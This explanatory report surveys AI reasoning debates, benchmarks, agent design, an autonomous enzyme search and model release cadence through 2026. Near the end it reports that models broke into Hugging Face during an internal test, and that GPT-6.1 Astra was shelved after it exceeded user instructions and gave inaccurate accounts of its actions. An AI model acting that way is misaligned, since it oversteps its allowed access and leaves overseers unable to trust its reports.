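A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer, but guessing explains at most part of the result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that also requires correct working, and reports that a base model often reached right answers through flawed steps. However, a smaller AI model judged the working, and it could also be wrong. Yue and colleagues had checked some of their base model's working by hand, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school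 problems it solved. They also found the same crossover in code, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Other experiments test whether training helps models combine skills in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and expressions with structures they had not seen. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on problems chained in pairs improved results on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 74%, compared with 46% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that accuracy was still near zero in most settings where a problem needed a different strategy from the one practised. So training can extend a familiar method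 to longer problems more easily than it can teach an unfamiliar one.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers an explanation for the lost solutions that follows from the GRPO formula. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 answers contains no correct one about 85% of the time. The model then learns nothing from that problem, but training on other problems keeps changing its weights, so it can lose the rare solution. Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on such problems, which improved both single-attempt accuracy and the number of problems solved with many attempts, compared with ordinary GRPO.

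The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' finding for the small open-weight models and standard recipes they studied, but Zhou's fix suggests that the narrowing comes from the recipe and can be corrected. It is also doubtful how far the finding extends to frontier models. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of two larger models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model, with equal token budgets. The versions scored similarly on an older mathematics test, but the reasoning versions did better on the AIME and on moderately hard puzzles, even when many attempts were allowed.

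The two explanations also differ less than they seem to. A base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it could produce a solution to almost any problem. But a solution with a one-in-a-million chance would take about 693,000 attempts to have a 50% chance of appearing, and someone would then have to recognise it. Training that makes the model produce such a solution routinely has, for practical purposes, created an ability.

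### Do models collapse on harder puzzles?

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple started the second dispute in June 2025. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks has $2^N - 1$ moves.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed completely, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. The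 paper concluded that such models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the test design for models' failures on the puzzles. Some River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a small boat, had no solution, yet models lost marks for failing them. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions risked exceeding the output limit, and models sometimes cut a list of moves short to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models handled 15 disks with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials.

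Apple's team removed the unsolvable puzzles and the longest Tower of Hanoi puzzles from a revised version of its paper. Output limits don't explain the main result, because with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, long before any limit. Writing a program that solves the puzzle isn't conclusive evidence of reasoning either, since the standard program is in many textbooks.

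A better explanation is that small slips add up. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one slip ruins the attempt, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. With 99% accuracy, it would solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with six disks (63 moves) 53% of the time, with seven disks 28% and with eight disks 8%. Its chance with ten disks would be about one in 29,000. A steady error rate of 1% therefore looks like a collapse when the success rate is plotted against the number of disks.

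*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the need to plan. Models received a list of words, each paired with a number, and were told which numbers to add to a running total. Models that didn't write out their working still failed after a while, and their error rate grew once the input contained earlier mistakes. Reasoning models largely avoided this growth in errors. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

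Actual errors follow a more complicated pattern than a constant $p$ implies. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks and found that a model of independent errors fitted the data badly. A formula with only two adjustable parameters, in which small errors in attention accumulate until they cross a threshold, fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one.

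Catching slips improves results, as we would expect if slips are the cause. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. It split the task into single moves and took a vote on each one. The system followed a strategy that its designers supplied, so the result shows accurate execution but provides little evidence about planning.

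Newer models still show steep drops. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found them on nine kinds of puzzle, testing models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests shallow pattern matching. Their own account of the Hanoi puzzle weakens this argument, because it derives a sharp collapse from a constant error rate per step.

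River Crossing remains the best evidence for Apple's side. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make a hundred correct Hanoi moves but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11, sometimes by the fourth move. Accumulated errors can't explain that failure. Apple's team suspected that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, which would mean the model relied on familiarity more than its Hanoi results suggest. "Collapse" describes neither result well, because the model mostly had the right method for Hanoi but made mistakes carrying it out, and it did poorly on River Crossing from the start.

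### Four tests and how fast they fell

Scores on difficult question sets rose quickly over the same period. GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. When GPQA was released in 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%, while people with or working towards a doctorate in the subject scored 65%. OpenAI reported 77% for o1 on the hardest subset, Diamond. In February 2026 Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the test no longer distinguishes between the best models.

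Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, has 2,500 specialist questions, from translating ancient inscriptions to advanced mathematics. The best models at launch scored below 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 44.4% without tools. A model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%, because some official answers are wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published literature contradicted about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology.

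FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, uses unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. When the benchmark launched in November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of the problems. A year later, GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the main set.

The ARC-AGI tests require no specialist knowledge. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored about 5% on the first version. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation. On the harder second version, models first scored below 10% in 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1% within a year. The third version, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, and leading models initially scored below 1%.

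These scores predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so they understate what the best models could do by late 2026.

### Physics calculations and open problems

When a question set's answers are published, there is always some doubt about whether a model saw them in training. Chandra and colleagues avoided most of this doubt by asking physicists for 50 research calculations whose answers had never been published. One problem about black holes took Raju, who had co-written the paper it builds on, about a day. The team estimated that, before modern AI agents existed, other experts would have needed several days to solve it.

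GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web access and 46 without, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 either way. The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then checked and found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. The researchers ran each agent only once, and some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, so a few answers could have leaked. Neither weakness undermines the main finding, because a numerical answer of this kind is almost impossible to guess.

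The problems were well defined and used known techniques. Chandra and colleagues reported that agents were still poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to an easier problem when the first proved too hard. As of October 2026, the researchers knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent.

AI systems have solved several open problems in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's proof, released in September, shows that they can, with a solution that blows up in finite time. AI agents also settled a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the study of random networks. The conjecture is that no infinite connected cluster exists exactly at the threshold where one becomes possible.

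On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

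According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof's length is also relevant to the puzzle dispute. A model working alone would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in 17 million lines, but Lean rejects invalid steps, so a mistake can be found and repaired before later steps depend on it.

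## What is agentic behaviour, and how is it built and tested?

Agentic behaviour means pursuing a task over many steps, with each action depending on the result of the last one. For example, a model behaves as an agent when it opens a file, changes the code to fix a bug and runs the tests, rather than only explaining how to fix it.

### Definitions of agents and autonomy

Definitions of an agent differ mainly in how much they require. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which includes a thermostat. In December 2024, Anthropic proposed a much narrower definition that requires a language model to direct its own steps and choose its own tools. If programmers fix the steps in advance, Anthropic calls the system a workflow. For example, a program that always translates an email, drafts a reply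 and files both is a workflow, even if a language model performs every step.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) instead uses a sliding scale that ranks systems higher the more they control their own operation. The top level is a model that writes and runs new code, so many coding agents are already fully autonomous by this standard. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, reserves full autonomy for systems that perform all tasks without oversight, and reports that none are in operation. The same coding agent could therefore rank at the top of one scale and well below the top of the other, without any disagreement about the facts.

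Researchers also disagree about what autonomy is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision, separate from capability. Its five levels depend on the user's role, which ranges from directing the agent at every step to merely observing it. A developer can lower a very capable agent's level by making it ask permission before each action. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines autonomy as the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision or correction. Requiring permission doesn't reduce autonomy under this definition, because the agent could still manage without it. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system must be able to change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention. An agent that works alone for a week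 on an assigned bug is therefore highly autonomous by the 2024 paper's definition, but may not be autonomous at all by ISO's.

The choice of definition can affect regulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that the field has no standard measure of autonomy, and that without one regulators may apply the same rules to a fixed workflow and to an agent that acts independently. Most tests don't provide this measure because, as *Defining AI Agents* notes, they measure capability. They show how far an agent can get unsupervised, but little about how much supervision its users actually provide.

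### One bug, step by step

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but charges for delivery on orders of exactly £50. A developer asks an agent to fix this. The scaffold puts the instruction into the model's input, along with descriptions of tools for searching the code, reading files, editing files and running commands.

The model first writes that the rule is probably in the checkout code. It then outputs a tool call, which is text in a fixed format, such as `{"tool": "search", "text": "free_delivery"}`. The model can't run the search itself, so the scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and adds the result, a line in a file called `delivery.py`, to the model's input. The model requests that file, finds the condition `total > 50`, and outputs an edit that changes it to `total >= 50`.

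Next, the model calls the tool that runs the shop's tests. One test fails, because the basket page has its own copy of the rule and still adds a delivery charge at £50. The scaffold returns the error message, and the model edits the second file and runs the tests again. They all pass. The model then writes a short summary for the developer, and the scaffold ends the run because the message contains no tool call. Scaffolds usually also end a run when it reaches a limit on steps, time or money, because a model can keep repeating a fix that doesn't work.

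The model's weights stay the same throughout. The transcript contains all the information gathered about the shop, grows with every step, and is the input for the next one.

### From ReAct to trained tool use

This loop became popular with ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a method that researchers at Princeton and Google introduced in October 2022. They prompted Google's PaLM model with a few examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions and their results. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the model completed 71% of tasks with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt that had actions but no thoughts. The thoughts helped the model keep track of what it had done and what remained.

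Acting didn't always help. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct scored about 27%, compared with 29% for chain-of-thought prompting with no access to Wikipedia. An unhelpful search result could disrupt the model's reasoning. A combination of the two methods did best, at 35%.

ReAct relied on the model imitating examples in the prompt, but developers have since trained models to use tools. In June 2023, OpenAI added function calling to its programming interface, using models trained to output calls in a set format that software can read reliably. Developers later applied reinforcement learning to whole runs, in which a model might edit files for an hour and receive a reward only if the tests pass at the end.

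An agent's score always measures the model and scaffold together, and the scaffold still matters a great deal. When OpenAI reviewed results on a set of real software bugs in 2024, GPT-4 had solved 2.7% of them with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one.

### Screens, long runs and teams

Many programs have no interface that a scaffold can call, so developers also train models to use a screen. Anthropic released this ability, called computer use, in October 2024. The model receives screenshots and gives the position of each click as a pair of coordinates. If the scaffold scales a screenshot of a 2,560-pixel-wide screen down by half to save tokens, it has to double the model's coordinates before clicking, and a 16-pixel-wide icon is only 8 pixels wide in the image the model receives. Some scaffolds also supply a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen. This list makes small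 targets easier to hit, but it is often incomplete.

In long runs, the transcript eventually exceeds the longest input the model accepts. One remedy is compaction, where the model summarises the run so far and the scaffold replaces the old transcript with the summary. If the summary leaves out a fix that has already failed, the model may well try it again. Agents can also keep notes in files, which preserves details as long as the model writes them down and later looks in the right file.

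Dividing the work among several agents also saves space. A lead agent splits a task into parts and gives each to another agent, which starts with an empty transcript and returns only its findings. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that such a team scored 90% higher than a single agent on its internal test of research tasks. But the teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many, so some of the gain came from extra computation. Teams suit work that splits into independent parts, such as reading fifty unrelated documents, but are less suited to editing a single program, where agents can easily undo each other's changes.

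### Why long tasks are hard, and why the simplest model is wrong

An agent is more likely to fail at tasks with more steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If the agent gets each of $n$ independent steps right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the task, it succeeds with probability $p^n$. If $p$ is 99%, it would complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

The shop example breaks this model. The agent's first edit was incomplete, which the formula counts as a failure, but the tests exposed the problem and the agent repaired it. Let $r$ be the probability that the agent notices and repairs a mistake. Only unrepaired mistakes ruin the task, so the chance of success becomes

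$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$ and recovers from a mistake with probability $r = 0.9$, it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Recovering from nine in ten mistakes raises the completion rate as much as making one-tenth as many mistakes would.

To recover from a mistake, an agent needs some sign that it happened and a way to reverse it. Coding makes both easier, since tests reveal errors and developers keep old versions. An agent that emails a customer the wrong refund amount may get no error message, and it can't unsend the email. One mistake can also make later ones more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found in models that didn't write out their working.

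Real steps also vary in difficulty. If 99 steps were certain to succeed and the remaining one succeeded 37% of the time, the overall rate would again be 37%, but practice on the easy steps would not raise it. A step also has no natural unit, which is one reason researchers often measure the length of tasks in hours of human work.

### Four benchmarks for agents

The four best-known agent benchmarks all score the result of a run and mostly don't score how the agent got there. The scores below come from the benchmarks' creators and from AI companies. The 2026 scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so current agents probably do better.

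| Benchmark | Tasks | Human comparison | Early score | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software issues | Estimated times only | 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview, April) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 command-line tasks | Human-written solutions, no success rate | 54.2% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | 82.0% (Claude Mythos Preview, April) |
| OSWorld | 369 computer tasks | 72.4% | 12.2% (best model, April 2024) | 79.6% (Claude Mythos Preview, April, revised version) |
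| τ-bench | 165 customer-service tasks | None | 61% retail, 35% airline (GPT-4o, June 2024) | 91.9% retail (Claude Opus 4.6, February, successor test) |

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects, almost half of them from the web framework Django. The agent receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before a human developer fixed it. Its changes have to pass tests that failed before the human fix, without breaking tests that already passed. OpenAI hired software developers in 2024 to remove unclear or unfair tasks from a larger set, leaving these 500. The developers estimated that 196 of them would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. A score above 90% therefore means that an agent can fix bugs, most of them small, in well-known projects, but passing the tests doesn't guarantee that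 the projects' maintainers would accept the code.

Terminal-Bench covers more kinds of work, such as training a small model, configuring a server and recovering lost data, all through text commands. Each task comes with a human-written solution and a set of tests that check the machine's final state. The solution proves that the task is possible, but nobody knows how often a typical expert would succeed.

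OSWorld is the only one of the four with a proper human success rate. Its tasks use ordinary programs such as spreadsheets, browsers and image editors, and a script checks whether the right file or setting has changed. The human participants were computer-science students who had not seen the tasks before. The best agents now score higher than the students did, but this doesn't quite show that agents are better than people at these tasks. The students took the original test, while the agents took a 2025 version in which the creators had repaired many faulty tasks. People who use the programs daily would probably also have scored higher than the students.

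τ-bench, a test from the software company Sierra, puts the agent to work for a shop or an airline. Another language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a policy document while it looks up and changes records. A customer may, for example, insist on moving a flight when the policy forbids changes to the cheapest tickets. The test compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct one, so an agent that gives in to the customer fails.

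### Average success and dependable success

A shop would not be satisfied with an agent that handles the same request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Sierra therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all of $k$ attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

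and the benchmark averages it over all tasks. This is the opposite of pass@k, for which one success in $k$ attempts is enough. With $k = 1$ both equal average success.

Two agents can have the same average score but differ in reliability. If one always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others, its average score and its pass^8 are both 50%. If the other has an even chance on every task, its average score is also 50%, but its pass^8 is $0.5^8$, or about 0.4%. A company could assign the first agent the tasks it always solves, but could not rely on the second for any task.

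When τ-bench was released, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, pass^8 would have been $0.61^8$, or about 2%. GPT-4o was thus between the two agents in the example. It almost always solved some tasks, but solved many others only sometimes.

On the telephone-support tasks that Sierra added in 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 99.3% in February 2026. That average implies a pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, of at least about 94%, because the chance of at least one failure in eight attempts is at most eight times the chance of failure in one. Agents have become fairly dependable on this test, at least with simulated customers and a short rulebook.

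### A search with 949 agent sessions

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the result of a much larger run. Its scientists had asked Claude Mythos 5, in a single brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens.

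That is about 227,000 tokens per session, which fits in a current model's input, whereas the whole search would have filled a million-token input more than 200 times. Many sessions must have run at once, so the 21.5 hours is the length of the whole campaign, not of any one agent's work. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

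One agent's report described a system, which Anthropic named ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. The agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye". It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's paper on the search, that conventional software sorts sequences by features researchers choose beforehand, so it can miss an anomaly that nobody thought to look for.

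The finding may not have been new to everyone. The enzyme was already known, and Anthropic's claim concerns the repeats and the partner gene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), University of Copenhagen biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this, but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it for code and drafts. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of ART.

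Outsiders can't check either side, since Mestre's drafts and Anthropic's training data are both private. Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence against simple recall. The session transcripts show the agent working from the DNA itself, and the team traced its remark to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The agent therefore probably did notice the pattern, though earlier training may have made the model more inclined to look there. If Mestre's account is right and there was no leak, the agents rediscovered something that specialists had found but not published. They would then deserve less credit for originality, but the finding would still be good evidence of ability.

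The dispute over human guidance is easier to assess. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the company's scientists with "only high-level direction". Mestre told CNN he thinks people contributed more than this suggests, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Anthropic's technical report partly supports him. As Bot Mutiny quotes it, the search ran "without human intervention", but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". People also chose the enzyme family and the database, selected which reports to pursue and did all the laboratory work. Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul also quotes.

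The agents were thus highly autonomous during the search but much less so before and after it. The search also suited them because it needed only one good report out of 19, and people could discard the rest. An agent that handles refunds does not have that room for error. The scientific work is also unfinished. The repeats produce distinct short RNAs during infection, but Anthropic's team has not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody yet knows what ART does.

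## How often have new capabilities appeared in released products?

From March 2023 to early December 2026, AI companies released about nine new kinds of ability in public products, or one every five months on average. The pace was very uneven, with five of the nine reaching general release within 13 weeks in late 2024. Both figures depend on which abilities count as new and on the date chosen for each.

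### A counting rule and nine abilities

An ability counts as new here if it let ordinary users of an AI product delegate a kind of task that earlier products of that sort could not do. Doing an old task better doesn't count. The preview date is the day a company first demonstrated the ability or opened it to selected users, if a product followed. General release means anyone could use that product at its listed price in at least one country, even if the company still called it a beta. A rival matches the ability when its own public product does the same kind of task, regardless of quality. The dates come from the companies' own announcements.

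| Ability | First preview | General release | First rival match | First open-weight match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | 14 March 2023 (GPT-4) | 25 September 2023 (ChatGPT) | 13 July 2023 (Google's Bard) | April 2023 (LLaVA) |
| Coding agent | 12 March 2024 (Cognition's Devin) | 10 December 2024 | 5 September 2024 (Replit Agent) | 21 May 2025 (Mistral's Devstral) |
| Live voice | 13 May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 24 September 2024 | 13 August 2024 (Gemini Live) | 18 September 2024 (Kyutai's Moshi) |
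| Reasoning model | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview) | Same day | 20 November 2024 (DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview) | 28 November 2024 (Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview) |
| Computer use | 22 October 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Same day | 23 January 2025 (OpenAI's Operator) | January 2025 (ByteDance's UI-TARS) |
| Research agent | 11 December 2024 (Gemini Deep Research) | Same day | 2 February 2025 (OpenAI's deep research) | September 2025 (Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch) |
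| Video with sound | 20 May 2025 (Google's Veo 3) | Same day | September 2025 (Alibaba's Wan 2.5) | October 2025 (Character.AI's Ovi) |
| Interactive virtual worlds | 5 August 2025 (Google's Genie 3) | 29 January 2026 (Project Genie) | August 2025 (Skywork's Matrix-Game 2.0) | Same model |
| Expert-level hacking | 7 April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 23 April 2026 (GPT-5.5) | None by late October 2026 |

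The open-weight column is the least certain. It lists the first widely used downloadable model with each capability, but researchers had often published weaker models earlier. For example, in December 2023, ten months before Anthropic released computer use, CogAgent could already work out from screenshots where to click.

The last row does not strictly follow the rule, because earlier models could already exploit some software flaws. It is included because Anthropic considered the improvement large enough to keep Mythos Preview from the public. Matches in this row are based on test scores. The general release also gave the public only part of the ability, because Fable 5, a model of the same class, has safeguards that can block hacking requests.

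Counting only new kinds of task also undercounts the new capabilities of 2026. The count includes virtual worlds and hacking but omits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because models had been doing mathematics for years.

### How long the gaps were

Four of the nine abilities had no delay between preview and general release. The longest delay was nine months, for Devin. The delay was 195 days for image input, 177 days for virtual worlds, 134 days for live voice, and between eight and twelve weeks for hacking.

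Rivals usually caught up quickly. The median time from the first preview of a capability to a rival's product was 92 days. In five of the nine cases, the rival's product was already out when the first company made its own generally available. For example, OpenAI demonstrated live voice in May 2024, but Google's paying users could hold a spoken conversation and interrupt the assistant six weeks before most of OpenAI's paying users could.

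The loose standard for a match makes rivals look faster than they were. Bard read images with the help of Google Lens, an existing image-search tool, and its answers weren't necessarily as good as GPT-4's. A stricter standard can make a gap much longer. Alibaba's open-weight reasoning model came 77 days after o1-preview, but DeepSeek-R1, which came after 130 days, more plausibly matched o1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. R1's gap shrinks to 46 days if it is measured from the full release of o1 on 5 December 2024.

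Part of the burst in late 2024 came from companies finishing products they had already shown. The five abilities that reached general release between 12 September and 11 December were first previewed at different times over nine months, from March to December.

Open-weight models took longest to match coding agents and research agents, at 14 and nine months. Most of the other matches took less than five months. This may be because an agent has to be dependable over many steps before people find it useful, while even a rough image reader is useful. A looser rule for what counts as a match would shorten these two waits, since people could already run an open-weight model in a coding scaffold in 2024, with weak results.

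### Abilities that companies had but did not release

Release dates depend on company decisions as well as technical achievements. OpenAI announced o3's results on 20 December 2024 and released the model on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. In October 2024, seven months before Veo 3, Meta showed Movie Gen, a system that made video with matching sound, but did not release it at the time.

In 2026 companies increasingly held models back because of what the models could do. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for at least eight weeks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the model was around seven months ahead of the trend. Someone who followed only public products would have missed this advance until GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview and scored nearly as high on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index (162, compared with 165).

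OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a similar delay. In July 2026, during an internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened security. It waited longer to resume certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted one of them on 28 August.

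On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In OpenAI's safety policy, this means a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. By that day, Astra had also solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science for about $2,000 (MacRumors, 2026). The model therefore had research-level ability at least 27 days before its launch on 3 September. Selected organisations got access first, and paying users and developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers kept access to its strongest hacking abilities.

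Some models are never released. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the unnamed model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. On 28 September, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

OpenAI seems to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because it lacked ability. OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But tests found that it could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026). Such behavior matters more in a model that people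 leave to work alone.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A list of public products therefore shows a gap of about two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and omits the model in between. That gap is not evidence of a slowdown in what OpenAI could build.

Some delays are short. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

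### How often companies release frontier models

New versions of existing models come out far more often than new kinds of ability. In 2023 OpenAI released two main versions of its best model, GPT-4 in March and GPT-4 Turbo in November, 237 days apart. Anthropic released three, Claude, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, at an average interval of 126 days. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, gives the average number of days between major releases since then:

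| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |

At those intervals, Anthropic's release rate rose from about three a year to more than twelve, and OpenAI's from between three and four to about ten. Anthropic's interval halved each year, but OpenAI's fell by only a third in 2026, so Segreto's description of a clean halving each year fits only Anthropic.

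Segreto's averages imply about 16 major releases from each company between January 2024 and mid-2026. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, a blog post, finds only 13 for Anthropic and 11 for OpenAI, even though it starts counting a year earlier. It also finds eight for Google, seven for Meta and five for DeepSeek. The totals presumably differ because the two sources define a major release differently. Both find that OpenAI and Anthropic have sped up their releases, so that conclusion is more reliable than any particular total.

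The apparent gap between a company's frontier releases can depend on whether a single model is counted. Epoch AI lists a Meta model called Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, with a score of 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. GPT-5.4, released a month earlier, scored 156.1. If GPT-5.4 is a frontier model, Muse Spark seems to be one too, but Segreto wrote in July 2026 that Meta had released no frontier language model for fifteen months.

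How often models are released also depends on the number of companies. Segreto points out that eight companies each release a major model every month or two, which makes the industry seem to release something every day. At that rate, a major model comes out every four to eight days on average. Four more companies releasing at the same rate would make releases 50% more frequent, even if no company had sped up and the best model were no better.

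### Why more releases need not mean faster progress

Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, suggested in June 2026 that if AI were helping to improve itself, companies should be releasing models and products more often. The prediction is reasonable, but companies can also release more often by splitting the same progress into smaller steps.

Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score rose at a constant rate of 14 points a year. Over much of the same period, the average time between OpenAI's releases fell from 103 days to 35. If one company had always held the record, each release would have added about 4 points at 103-day intervals and about 1.3 points at 35-day intervals. At the shorter interval, the company would have released three times as many models but made no more progress per year.

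Some new models are not measurably more capable than their predecessors. On the index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 149.7 in November and GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 in December. The margins of error are several points wide, so the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is too small to show which is more capable. GPT-5.1 may still have been cheaper, faster or more pleasant to use, any of which is a good commercial reason to release it.

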